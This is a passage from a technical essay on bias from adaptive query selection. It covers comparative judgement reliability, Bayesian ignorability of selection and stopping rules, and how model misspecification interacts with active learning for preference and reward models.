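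In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) give an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive study, 0.82 for the round robin and 0.70 for the random study. (They later revised the last two figures upwards by 0.02.) Adaptive pairing may therefore have brought some real gain, though less than half of the apparent one. Even that is uncertain, because the scores from random pairs agreed slightly better than those from adaptive pairs with the Principal Examiner's marks for the same essays and for a different essay.

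Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed these judgements and found the stretching directly in the scores. The table gives the standard deviation of the essays' scores for several ways of fitting the Bradley-Terry model. The combined data include all three sets of judgements, about 31 per essay, so estimates from them should be closest to the truth.

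| Fitting method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Bramley and Vitello reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Firth's penalty | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment (0.3) | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment (0.3) | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment (0.5) | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

In the original analysis, the adaptive scale was about three times as wide as the combined one. Its SSR was also higher, even though the combined data had more than twice as many judgements per essay. More judgements should not make a scale less reliable, so this suggested that the adaptive SSR was wrong.

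### Penalties and the bootstrap

Without a correction, the model gives an infinite score to an essay that wins all of its comparisons. Analysts therefore apply a penalty, which slightly adjusts each essay's number of wins and pulls extreme scores inwards. The results in the table's adaptive column depend heavily on which penalty is used, and Hamilton and Tawn used simulations with known true scores to find out which penalties work.

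Each simulation covered 100 items over 20 rounds, with every item in one comparison per round. The true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and followed a normal, two-peaked or skewed distribution. Pairing was either random or Swiss. Each of the six combinations had 1,000 simulations, and each simulation was fitted with four penalties. All four worked well with random pairs. With Swiss pairing, three of them gave strong items scores that were much too high and weak items scores that were much too low: Firth's penalty (a standard statistical correction), the dummy item (which adds imaginary wins and losses against an average item) and the ε-adjustment (the most common penalty in comparative judgement). Only the α-adjustment recovered a standard deviation close to 2, though some bias remained for a few extreme items.

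The formulas for two of the penalties help to explain the difference. Each adds a small amount $a_r$ to the wins of item $r$:

$$a_r^{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon\Big(1 - 2\,\frac{w_r}{m_r}\Big), \qquad a_r^{\alpha} = \alpha\Big(1 - 2\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq r} p_{rj}}{n-1}\Big)$$

Here $w_r$ is the item's number of wins, $m_r$ its number of comparisons, $n$ the number of items, and $p_{rj}$ the estimated probability that it beats item $j$. The ε-adjustment depends on the share of comparisons an item won. Under adaptive pairing, that share stays near one half even for very strong items, because they are paired with other strong items. The α-adjustment uses the item's estimated chances against all the others, including those it was never compared with. For example, if an essay won 12 of 20 close contests but has an estimated 95% chance of beating an average rival, and both constants are 0.3, the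 ε-adjustment removes 0.06 of a win and the α-adjustment removes 0.27.

The α-adjustment still has to be tuned. In the table, a constant of 0.5 gives a plausible spread for the adaptive GCSE data but shrinks the spread too much for the random data. The right strength depends on how adaptive the selection rule is and how the true scores are spread, which an analyst may not know in advance.

Hamilton and Tawn show that for any given set of comparisons and outcomes, the Bradley-Terry estimate is the same whether the schedule was random or adaptive. The adaptive rule picks pairs based on earlier answers that the analyst can see, so its choices add nothing to the likelihood of the scores. The pairing method still matters because it changes how often each possible dataset occurs, and datasets that lead to extreme scores occur more often under adaptive pairing.

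A coin example shows how this can happen. If you toss a fair coin ten times, the share of heads averages 0.5 over many repetitions. If you instead toss it until the first head, half of the runs give a share of 1, a quarter give 1/2, an eighth give 1/3, and so on, for an average of about 0.69. The share is calculated the same way in both cases, but the second stopping rule produces too many short runs with a high share of heads.

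Because the bias comes from repeating the whole procedure, an analyst can measure it by simulating that procedure. This is the idea of Hamilton and Tawn's remedy, which is a form of bootstrap. They fit the scores once, treat them as if they were true, and simulate new assessments under the same pairing rule. Only the random first round of pairings stays fixed. They then fit each simulated assessment and see how far the scores drift on average from the ones that generated them:

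$$\hat\lambda_i^{\text{corrected}} = \hat\lambda_i - \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\hat\lambda_i^{(s)} - \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the original score of item $i$ and $\hat\lambda_i^{(s)}$ its score in simulation $s$. If an essay has a score of 3.0 and the simulations give it 3.6 on average, the procedure overshoots by 0.6 and the corrected score is 2.4.

With 40 simulations per assessment, this brought the bias close to zero under both kinds of pairing, all three distributions and all four penalties. The simulated assessments also give confidence intervals. But the analyst needs to know the exact pairing rule, and Hamilton and Tawn could not correct the GCSE data this way because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. The method also simulates judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, so these tests don't show how well it works for judges who don't.

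More data should also reduce the problem, because with enough comparisons between two strong items, the share each wins will show how close they are. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* that a Bayesian version of the model converges on the right scores under adaptive pairing if the pairing rule keeps making some random choices. But the proof describes what happens as the number of comparisons grows indefinitely, and a typical school assessment stops at about 20 per essay, so it offers schools limited reassurance.

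### The developers' reply

The method's developers came to accept the criticism, partly because of a puzzle in their own data. In a study for the International Baccalaureate, two teams of judges separately ranked the same essays. Kimbell reports an SSR of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.64 between the two rankings. If 95% of the variation in each scale had been real, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Two studies of mathematics work had found higher correlations, of 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR around 0.9.

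Rangel-Smith and Lynch studied the problem in 2018 for the company that ran the system. They simulated assessments of 100 items over 40 rounds, with different levels of adaptivity and different true spreads. The SSR was too high for about the first ten rounds, especially when judges were inconsistent. Random pairing inflated it less, but with expert judges, who separate good work from bad sharply, random pairing needed about ten more rounds to reach the same true reliability. They recommended keeping the members of a pair at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart in estimated score, instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting the SSR before round 15 with the smaller gap, or round 12 with the larger one.

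Bramley told Kimbell that he thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. He also thought a true standard deviation of 1.9 was realistic, the value Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate with inexperienced judges. But he asked whether adaptivity was worth having, since random pairing gives a secure result and only takes somewhat longer.

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests that adaptive pairing clearly helps only if the true scores are widely spread. A pair 0.67 apart contributes $p(1-p) = 0.22$ units of information, close to the maximum of 0.25, while a pair 1.5 apart contributes 0.15. If the true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, random pairs average about 0.12. The safer adaptive rule then gains only about a fifth per comparison at a gap of 1.5, and at a gap of 2.5 it contributes 0.07, which is worse than random pairing.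 With the standard deviation of 6.6 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch use for expert judges, random pairs average only about 0.04, so adaptive pairing has a clear advantage. Earlier adaptive studies reported wide spreads, but they don't establish that the true spread is wide, because adaptive pairing may have produced those results.

In response, No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme, while RM Education bought the Goldsmiths algorithm and adopted the recommended changes. Kimbell prefers to think of adaptivity as something to turn up or down, and *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Buckley and Kimbell, 2026) describes the evidence for the method's reliability as strong. RM Compare acknowledges in *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* that the inflation was real and considers it addressed. It cites a study of spoken language in which a high SSR accompanied close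 agreement between the adaptive ranking and experts' marks.

Research on comparative judgement in general has been fairly favourable to the SSR. Kinnear and colleagues conclude from their 101 datasets that it is a reliable stand-in for agreement between judges, but they advise researchers to require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. But an average over many studies doesn't show that the SSR is reliable under every pairing rule, and the SSR from Bramley's coin-tossing judges would have passed the stricter threshold too. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* recommends 41 comparisons per item, about four times as many as Kinnear and colleagues recommend, because estimating the spread of scores accurately takes many comparisons even without an adaptive rule.

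RM Compare nevertheless advises users to plan for around ten comparisons per item, watch the SSR during the session and add rounds only if it has not reached the target. Ten comparisons per item is roughly ten rounds, fewer than the 12 to 15 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch set as the minimum for trusting the statistic. Stopping as soon as the SSR reaches 0.8 also makes the amount of data depend on earlier answers.

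## Whether Bayesian inference can ignore how queries were chosen

Hamilton and Tawn's bootstrap correction works only if the analyst knows the pairing rule. Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argue that a Bayesian analyst doesn't need to know the rule. They accept that adaptive questions give biased estimates in repeated simulations, as Hauser and Toubia found, but argue that an analyst can ignore this bias once the data have been collected. The argument is valid, but its premises can be false for preference data.

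### How the selection rule cancels

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible preferences $\theta$ before anyone has answered. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under each value of $\theta$, and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over preferences given the data.

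Let $q_t$ be the query at step $t$, $y_t$ the answer, and $h_{t-1}$ everything recorded before that step. In *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) split the probability of the whole record into two kinds of factor:

$$P(q_1,y_1,\dots,q_T,y_T \mid \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(q_t \mid h_{t-1})\; P(y_t \mid q_t, \theta)$$

$Q$ is the selection rule, and $P$ is the model of how people answer, such as the Bradley-Terry model. The formula assumes that an answer depends on the person's preferences and the current query, but not on earlier ones. Fatigue would break this assumption unless the model allowed for it, for example by letting answers get noisier as the survey goes on.

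The formula also assumes that $\theta$ doesn't appear in $Q$. This holds even for a rule that looks for pairs a person values about equally, because the rule uses only an estimate of the person's preferences, which the software computes from earlier answers. Anyone with the record could repeat the computation, so the choice of query adds no information about $\theta$. The same is true if the rule makes some random choices, as long as the randomness doesn't depend on the person.

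Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_t Q(q_t \mid h_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid q_t,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_t Q(q_t \mid h_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid q_t,\theta')\,d\theta'} = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_t P(y_t \mid q_t,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_t P(y_t \mid q_t,\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The $Q$ factors are the same for every value of $\theta$, so they come out of the integral and cancel. The factors from a rule for when to stop asking cancel in the same way.

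Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave general conditions for this kind of cancellation, called ignorability. In an adaptive survey, the missing data are the answers to queries that nobody asked. A Bayesian analyst can ignore why they are missing if two conditions hold. First, the answers must be "missing at random", which means that, given the recorded answers, which answers are missing doesn't depend on what those answers would have been. Second, the parameters of the selection process must be distinct from $\theta$. For conclusions about repeated sampling, Rubin also requires the data to be "observed at random", which roughly means that the pattern of missing answers can't depend on the recorded answers either. Adaptive selection violates this condition by design, which is why Hauser and Toubia could find a bias that Liu, Otter and Allenby consider ignorable.

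David MacKay applied the Bayesian view to active learning in his 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. He warns in the abstract that all of his selection criteria assume the set of hypotheses is correct, and that this may be their main weakness. The cancellation has the same weakness, because a posterior built on the wrong $P$ can be wrong even when $Q$ cancels.

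Even with the right $P$, the cancellation applies only to inference about $\theta$. It does not correct the bias in the plain average of a model's errors over the chosen queries. In the example with ordinary and contested prompts, the developer could estimate the error on each kind from any mix of queries, but would still have to weight the two estimates by each kind's share of the target.

### A second question only after a no

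*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) uses a very small adaptive design to illustrate the issue. Suppose a researcher asks someone whether they prefer the more detailed of two responses. The researcher stops if the answer is yes and asks once more, about a different pair, if it is no. The person says yes with probability $\theta$ each time.

The table shows the three possible outcomes and their probabilities when the true rate is 0.5. The last column gives the average of the posterior under a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

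| Answers | Probability if $\theta = 0.5$ | Share of yes answers | Likelihood | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 1 | $\theta$ | 0.67 |
| No, yes | 0.25 | 0.5 | $(1-\theta)\,\theta$ | 0.50 |
| No, no | 0.25 | 0 | $(1-\theta)^2$ | 0.25 |

The share of yes answers averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, well above the true rate of 0.5. In general, it averages $\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta(1-\theta)$. But the likelihoods are the same as in a study with a fixed number of questions. For example, a single yes would also give the likelihood $\theta$ if the researcher had always planned to ask one question. The posterior is therefore the same whether or not the analyst knows about the rule.

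The posterior mean is still biased. Over repeated runs, it averages 0.52 when the true rate is 0.5, and only 0.65 when the true rate is 0.9. Danaf and colleagues note that Bayesian estimates are almost always biased in this sense.

The posterior mean matches a different average, that of the true rates among people who gave the same answers. Imagine 1,200 people whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the uniform prior assumes. On average, 600 of them say yes the first time, 200 say no and then yes, and 400 say no twice. The true rates average 0.67 in the first group, 0.50 in the second and 0.25 in the third, which are also the posterior means. The raw shares of yes answers match these averages only in the second group, and across all 1,200 people they average 0.58, while the true rates average 0.50.

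Repeated-sampling bias is an average over possible answers with the preferences held fixed, while the posterior averages over possible preferences given the observed answers. An estimate can be biased in the first sense and still be correct in the second, so both sides in the conjoint dispute can be right. Hauser and Toubia gave their 1,000 simulated respondents identical tastes, so they averaged only over errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the ordinary regression they used gives the same values as the posterior mean under a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible. A Bayesian analyst with that prior would therefore report the same inflated values for the laptop bag's features. A prior that matched the spread of real tastes would make extreme estimates less extreme.

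Removing the bias completely can also waste data. In the two-question design, the only estimate that is unbiased for every true rate is 1 if the first answer is yes and 0 otherwise, so it ignores the second answer.

Berger and Wolpert also argue that adjusting for the rule increases error. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the researcher plans a single question or uses the adaptive design, and the person answers yes to the first question. An analyst might estimate the rate as 1.0 under the single-question plan and 0.8 under the adaptive design, to allow for the adaptive design's bias. Using 0.9 in both cases would lower the expected squared error by 0.01, whatever the true rate. This argument is part of their case for the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity.

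### Stopping when the result looks good

The principle is harder to accept when someone stops collecting data because they like the result. Suppose a developer compares two chatbots and keeps collecting votes until the 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero. If the chatbots are equally good, the interval will still exclude zero eventually, though this may take an enormous number of votes. An analyst with a flat prior reports the same interval as if the number of votes had been fixed in advance, even though this procedure always produces an interval that misses the true difference of zero.

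The statistician Peter Armitage accepted in 1959 that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, and he counted this against them. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes his comment on someone who stops in this way: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

Berger and Wolpert reply that the prior causes the problem. A flat prior gives no special weight to a difference of exactly zero, so an analyst who thinks the chatbots may be equally good should give that possibility its own probability. In their numerical example, the average of 10,000 observations is three standard errors from zero. If the analyst puts half the prior probability on exactly zero, the posterior probability of zero is about 78%, even though a standard significance test would firmly reject the hypothesis of zero difference.

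This answers Armitage only if the analyst has a sensible prior. Engineers who fit a reward model by maximum likelihood don't use a prior, so they lack this protection against a convenient stopping point.

### Discarded warm-up answers

Danaf and colleagues set two conditions for reliable estimates from adaptive choices. The first queries must not depend on the person's preferences, and the analysis must include all the data used to choose later queries. Analysts may be tempted to break the second condition by leaving out early answers, which can look like preparation.

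Suppose the researcher in the two-question example throws away everyone's first answer. The 600 remaining answers come from people who first said no, and only 200 of those answers are yes. An analyst who treated all 600 as ordinary first answers would estimate a rate of 0.67 for each of the 200 people who said yes, but their true rates average 0.50.

In the formula, dropping a first query $q_0$ and its answer $y_0$ changes the selection factor for the next query to

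$$Q(q_1 \mid \theta) = \sum_{y_0} P(y_0 \mid q_0, \theta)\; Q(q_1 \mid q_0, y_0)$$

This contains $\theta$, so it no longer cancels. The system's choice of $q_1$ is now evidence about the missing answer, and the analyst has ignored that evidence.

Danaf and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of an app that recommends monthly travel plans. Each of 10,000 people saw 16 menus, and each menu offered three plans and the option to refuse them all. The app filled the first two menus at random. For each later menu, it chose the three plans out of ten that it estimated the person would value most. The table gives estimates of what the average person would pay per month for two features, and the value of having any plan, apart from its features.

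| Menus in the analysis | Transit access (true value $100) | Bike sharing (true value $50) | Having any plan (true value −$50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $96 | $49 | −$50 |
| 3 only | $191 | $91 | $99 |
| 1 to 5 | $97 | $49 | −$50 |
| 3 to 5 | $118 | $59 | −$15 |
| 1 to 16 | $99 | $50 | −$51 |
| 3 to 16 | $100 | $50 | −$42 |

An analyst who uses only each person's third menu overestimates the value of transit by 91% and concludes that people like having a plan for its own sake, when they would rather not have one. The sample of 10,000 doesn't fix this, because the same error occurs for each person. Including more menus per person reduces the error, because the analysis then covers most of the choices that shaped the later menus. Danaf and colleagues say they have no proof that this holds in other settings.

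The direction of the error depends on the rule. In a second simulation, the app recommended the three plans most similar to the person's last choice. Using only the third menu, the estimated value of having any plan was −$137, which was too low instead of too high.

Adaptive conjoint software begins by asking people to rate how important each feature is to them. Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia left these ratings out of the estimation in their simulation. They also report that Liu, Otter and Allenby concluded that the bias is ignorable if the analyst models the ratings and the later answers together. But the missing ratings can't fully explain the bias, because the example with the mesh pocket and the handle uses every answer and its estimates are still too high on average.

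Splitting a dataset can cause the same bias as discarding part of it. For example, if an adaptive survey alternates between urban and suburban trips, an analyst can't validly fit a separate model to each half, because the survey used answers about one kind of trip to choose questions about the other.

Dropping pilot labels should matter less for a reward model with one set of parameters for everyone than for a system that estimates each user's tastes from a handful of answers. In the shared model, thousands of later answers inform the same parameters, so they soon outweigh the lost evidence.

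### Selection on information outside the record

The selection factor also fails to cancel if the system uses information about people's preferences that is missing from the analyst's data. Suppose half of an assistant's users prefer the detailed response 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time. A system uses their chat histories to identify the first half and queries only those users. If the analyst doesn't have the histories and fits one rate for everyone, the posterior settles near 80%, while the true average is 50%. If the analyst adds the histories to the model, the posterior settles near 80% for the first half and stays as wide as the prior for the second half, as it should, because the system never queried them.

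Berger and Wolpert give an example in which the missing information is time. An experimenter wants to know whether a success rate is 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive about once a second if it is 0.49, but only about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experimenter stops at the first observation after a minute. Sixty successes and failures provide almost no evidence about which rate is right, but knowing whether they took a minute or two and a half days is enough to identify it. The solution is to record the arrival times and include them in the likelihood.

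They consider such cases rare in practice, provided that the analyst includes everything observed, but this condition is hard to meet with preference data. Danaf and colleagues assume that the set of options from which the system chooses is unrelated to the person's tastes, and they admit that this is often false. For example, a travel survey can't offer car trips to people without a driving licence, and having a licence partly reflects how much someone likes driving. Similarly, people who type their own prompts into a chatbot choose the topic, and their tastes in responses may differ from those of people who ask about other things.

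### Differences between people

Even with a complete record, an analyst can get the wrong answer by assuming that everyone has the same rate of saying yes. In the two-question example, the 1,200 people give 1,800 answers, of which 800 are yes. Pooling the answers gives an estimate of 44%, although the average rate across people is 50%. The estimate is too low because people who tend to say no get the second question more often and so contribute more answers. If everyone had the same rate of 50%, the pooled estimate would be correct.

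The pooled figure is too low, while the average of the individual shares, 58%, is too high. Hauser and Toubia's laptop-bag data showed the same pattern. Including more people would not correct either figure.

A hierarchical model, which gives each person their own rate and estimates how the rates vary across the population, can ignore how the queries were chosen. In the example, evenly spread rates would produce the three outcomes in the proportions given (a half, a sixth and a third), so a model that allows for such a spread can recover it without knowing the selection rule. Danaf and colleagues used a hierarchical model in their travel simulation, and its estimates were close to the truth when they included every menu. They also cite a study of freight surveys by Tony Fowkes, who found significant bias when he fitted one model to several respondents but not when he fitted each respondent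 separately.

### Approximate posteriors and random exploration

The cancellation applies to the exact posterior, which is rarely available for a large model. Approximations are harmless if they only affect which query comes next, because $Q$ can be any function of the record. Some of Jayasinghe and colleagues' pairing rules estimate how much each possible comparison would improve the ranking. With 20 items, there are 190 pairs with two outcomes each, so an exact calculation would take 380 simulations of the posterior before every comparison. They therefore use a quick normal approximation to choose the pair and a more careful sampling method to estimate the scores.

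Approximating the final posterior is riskier. A reward model fit by maximum likelihood gives only a single best estimate. In the two-question example, that estimate is the share of yes answers. After an immediate yes it is 100%, although people who give that answer have an average yes rate of 67%. The estimate doesn't depend on the selection rule, so it satisfies the likelihood principle, but it lacks the exact posterior's accuracy. The cancellation doesn't guarantee that accuracy for a small ensemble of such models either.

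An exact posterior can still be uninformative if the selection rule never picks the right pairs to compare, which is why Jayasinghe and colleagues' convergence proof relies on choosing some pairs at random. The proof requires each pair's long-run share of the comparisons to stay above a fixed minimum, and a rule that always picks the most informative pair may not satisfy this. If these shares also converge, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate. Eventually, a 95% Bayesian interval will also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

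Whether the random choices help in practice is less clear. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated 450 comparisons among 15 items, which form 105 possible pairs. A rule that always chose the most uncertain pair covered only 49% of the pairs. Choosing a pair at random 20% of the time raised coverage to 72%, but the final ranking was no more accurate, and sometimes slightly less accurate. The Bradley-Terry model could fill in the missing pairs because the simulated choices followed that model, but real people's choices may not.

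## When the preference model is wrong

Jayasinghe and colleagues' model could fill in pairs that nobody had compared because the simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but real people may not follow it. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches how people answer. Its best-fitting parameters then depend on which queries are in the data. A Bayesian analyst can still ignore the selection rule, but the resulting posterior is correct only under the misspecified model. The bias from adaptive dependence shrinks as people give more answers, but the error from misspecification remains.

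### One rate for two kinds of prompt

In the earlier example, people prefer the more detailed response 70% of the time on ordinary prompts and 45% of the time on contested ones. The target is 80% ordinary prompts, and the chosen queries are 80% contested. Suppose an analyst fits a model with a single rate $\theta$ for all prompts. If a share $s_k$ of the queries is of kind $k$, where the true rate is $p_k$, the expected log loss is

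$$-\sum_k s_k\big[p_k\log\theta+(1-p_k)\log(1-\theta)\big]$$

This is smallest at $\theta=\sum_k s_k p_k$, the average of the true rates weighted by the shares of the queries.

| Model | Learned from random queries | Learned from chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared rate | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50 |
| A rate for each kind | 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.70 and 0.45 |

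Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate of 0.65 gives the detailed response a reward advantage of $\ln(0.65/0.35)=0.62$, and a rate of 0.50 gives it none. A policy trained on the selected data would have no incentive to add detail, even though people in the target population prefer it 65% of the time.

The shared rate of 0.65 is also wrong for both kinds of prompt, but it is the best single number for the target. The model with two rates recovers the true rates from either mixture, and the choice of queries affects only its precision. Only 200 of 1,000 chosen queries are about ordinary prompts, so the standard error of the rate for ordinary prompts is 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.6. If the rule never picked an ordinary prompt, even this model could not estimate their rate.

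### Why the mixture matters only for a wrong model

The same reasoning applies to models with many parameters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

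Here $\omega$ is the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\tilde P$ describes how often each pair appears among the queries. The KL term measures the gap between the true and predicted probabilities, and is zero only when they are equal. A correct model can close every gap at once, so the weighting of pairs doesn't matter as long as each one appears. When the model is wrong, it can close some gaps only by widening others, and the fit gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often.

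Pukdee and colleagues trained small neural networks on simulated choices among 16 items. When the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, increasing the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they did not, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The scores kept approaching their best-fitting values in both cases, so the remaining error came mostly from the model's form.

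A model can be wrong even if people follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The policy has one parameter, which moves probability between the best and middle responses and barely affects the worst. If all three pairs appear equally often, DPO makes the best response more likely. If instead 50 of every 60 comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, with five for each of the other pairs, DPO can only fit the middle response's frequent wins by taking probability from the best response. The trained policy then prefers the middle response, although people choose the best one over it 73% of the time.

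### Fitting a line to a curve

Researchers established the link between misspecification and biased designs long before language models. Sloman and colleagues cite George Box and Norman Draper's 1959 work on regression, and work on active learning by Masashi Sugiyama (2005) and Francis Bach (2006). Bach studied generalised linear models, which include the logistic regression used to fit rewards from features.

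Suppose an outcome equals $x^2$, and all values of $x$ between 0 and 1 are equally common in use. If an experimenter assumes the relationship is a straight line, the most informative values to query are 0 and 1. The line through those two points is $y=x$, which has an average squared error of 1/30 across the range. The best line, $y=x-1/6$, has an error of 1/180. The most informative queries therefore lead to six times the error of the best line, and repeating them doesn't reduce it.

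Sloman and colleagues wanted to know how this harm depends on how wrong the model is. They measure misspecification by the average divergence between the truth and the best version of the model:

$$\mathscr{D}=\int \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta^*)\big)\,g(x)\,dx$$

where $f(x)$ is the true distribution of outcomes, $m(x,\theta^*)$ is the prediction with the best parameters for the target, and $g$ is the target distribution. For the single-rate model in the example, $\mathscr{D}$ is 0.8 × KL(0.70‖0.65) + 0.2 × KL(0.45‖0.65) = 0.021. They measure active learning bias as the proportional increase in expected loss over the best parameters. In the example, using 0.50 instead of 0.65 raises the log loss in the target from 0.647 to 0.693, a bias of 7%.

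In the paper's main simulations, the true relationship was quadratic and the target was spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each of the 1,000 simulated experiments had 100 queries. With a quadratic or cubic model, choosing queries by expected information gain reduced the loss faster than random sampling, and both methods ended at the same level. The cubic model was more complicated than necessary but still correct, because it matches the true relationship when its extra coefficient is zero. With a straight-line model, choosing queries by expected information gain led to worse predictions than random sampling.

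The bias was larger in experiments where $\mathscr{D}$ was larger. The answers don't affect the sequence of queries in these regressions, so a worse model didn't lead to worse queries. The same unrepresentative queries caused more bias when the model was further from the truth.

### Assuming more noise

Sloman and colleagues also found that the bias disappeared in these simulations when the model assumed much noisier outcomes, with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100. The largest value of $\mathscr{D}$ fell from 4.44 to 1.85, because wider predictions overlap more with the truth. Assuming more noise also changes which queries look informative, so they repeated the test with the original queries. The bias fell by almost as much, so the change in queries did not explain the drop.

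Part of this improvement comes from how loss was measured. The log loss divides each squared error by the assumed variance, so assuming 100 times the variance makes the same error count a hundredth as much, though the line itself may be no better. In a reward model, assuming noisier choices may achieve even less. If nothing limits the size of the rewards, the fit can compensate by scaling them all up, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The assumption matters only when a prior or a penalty limits the rewards. In a yes-or-no version of the regression problem, where the coefficients had a prior, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never removed it.

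### Simulated gamblers

The paper's preference-learning experiment used 200 randomly generated gambles. Each offered some chance of a gain $G$ and otherwise a loss $L$, and a simulated person chose between taking the gamble and getting nothing. The target gave all 200 equal weight. The model assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is

$$V=p\,G^{\alpha}-(1-p)(-L)^{\alpha}$$

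and the person accepts it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\epsilon V})$. The only unknown is $\alpha$, which controls how quickly larger amounts lose their added appeal.

When the simulated people really followed this formula, information gain and random sampling reached nearly the same loss, and information gain got there sooner. In the other condition, people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better:

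$$V=w(p)\,G^{\alpha}-w(1-p)\,\Lambda\,(-L)^{\alpha},\qquad w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

They distorted probabilities through $w$ and gave losses up to twice the weight of gains through $\Lambda$. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 queries each, actively chosen queries consistently led to higher loss than random ones. The bias again tended to grow with $\mathscr{D}$, although less reliably than in the regressions. It shrank when the model assumed noisier choices, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 instead of its true value of 1.

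One reason chosen queries can be so unhelpful here is that expected information gain doesn't count evidence that the model is wrong. For example, under the assumed formula, a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing 10 dollars has a value of zero whatever $\alpha$ is, so the model always predicts that people accept it half the time. A person with $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\Lambda=1.5$ would accept only 33% of the time, so a few dozen answers would suggest that the model is wrong. But because the predicted answer doesn't depend on $\alpha$, the question's expected information gain is zero and the rule would rank it last.

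These simulations had a single unknown parameter, and a large reward model is far more flexible. They show that the bias can occur in preference learning, but not how large it would be in a particular reward model.

### Three parts of the error

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a wrong model's error into three parts. Let $f^\star$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best prediction the model can make for the target, and $\hat f$ the prediction it actually learns. The average squared error over the target $p$ is then

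$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat f-f^\star)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\bar f-f^\star)^2\big]}_{\text{misspecification bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation bias}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\bar f-f^\star)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]}_{\text{error (de-)amplification}}$$

Misspecification bias is the error that would remain even with the best possible parameters, so no choice of queries can reduce it. Estimation bias is the distance between the predictions of the learned parameters and those of the best parameters, and it depends on both the queries and chance. The (de-)amplification term measures whether these two errors tend to point in the same direction.

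For example, suppose the true rate on some query is 0.70 and the best version of the model, $\bar f$, predicts 0.65, which is 0.05 too low. If the learned model predicts 0.68, its estimation error of +0.03 offsets part of $\bar f$'s error, which is de-amplification. If it predicts 0.62, the two errors add up to 0.08, which is amplification. De-amplification can't make the learned model better than $\bar f$ over the whole target, because $\bar f$ is the best by definition. At most, it cancels the estimation bias.

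In the single-rate example, $\bar f$ is 0.65 and $\hat f$ is 0.50. The misspecification bias is 0.010, the estimation bias is 0.0225 and the last term is zero, for a total of 0.0325. The last term is always zero when predictions are a weighted sum of features with unrestricted weights and $\bar f$ is the least-squares fit to the target. This is why it didn't appear in Sugiyama's 2005 decomposition for linear regression.

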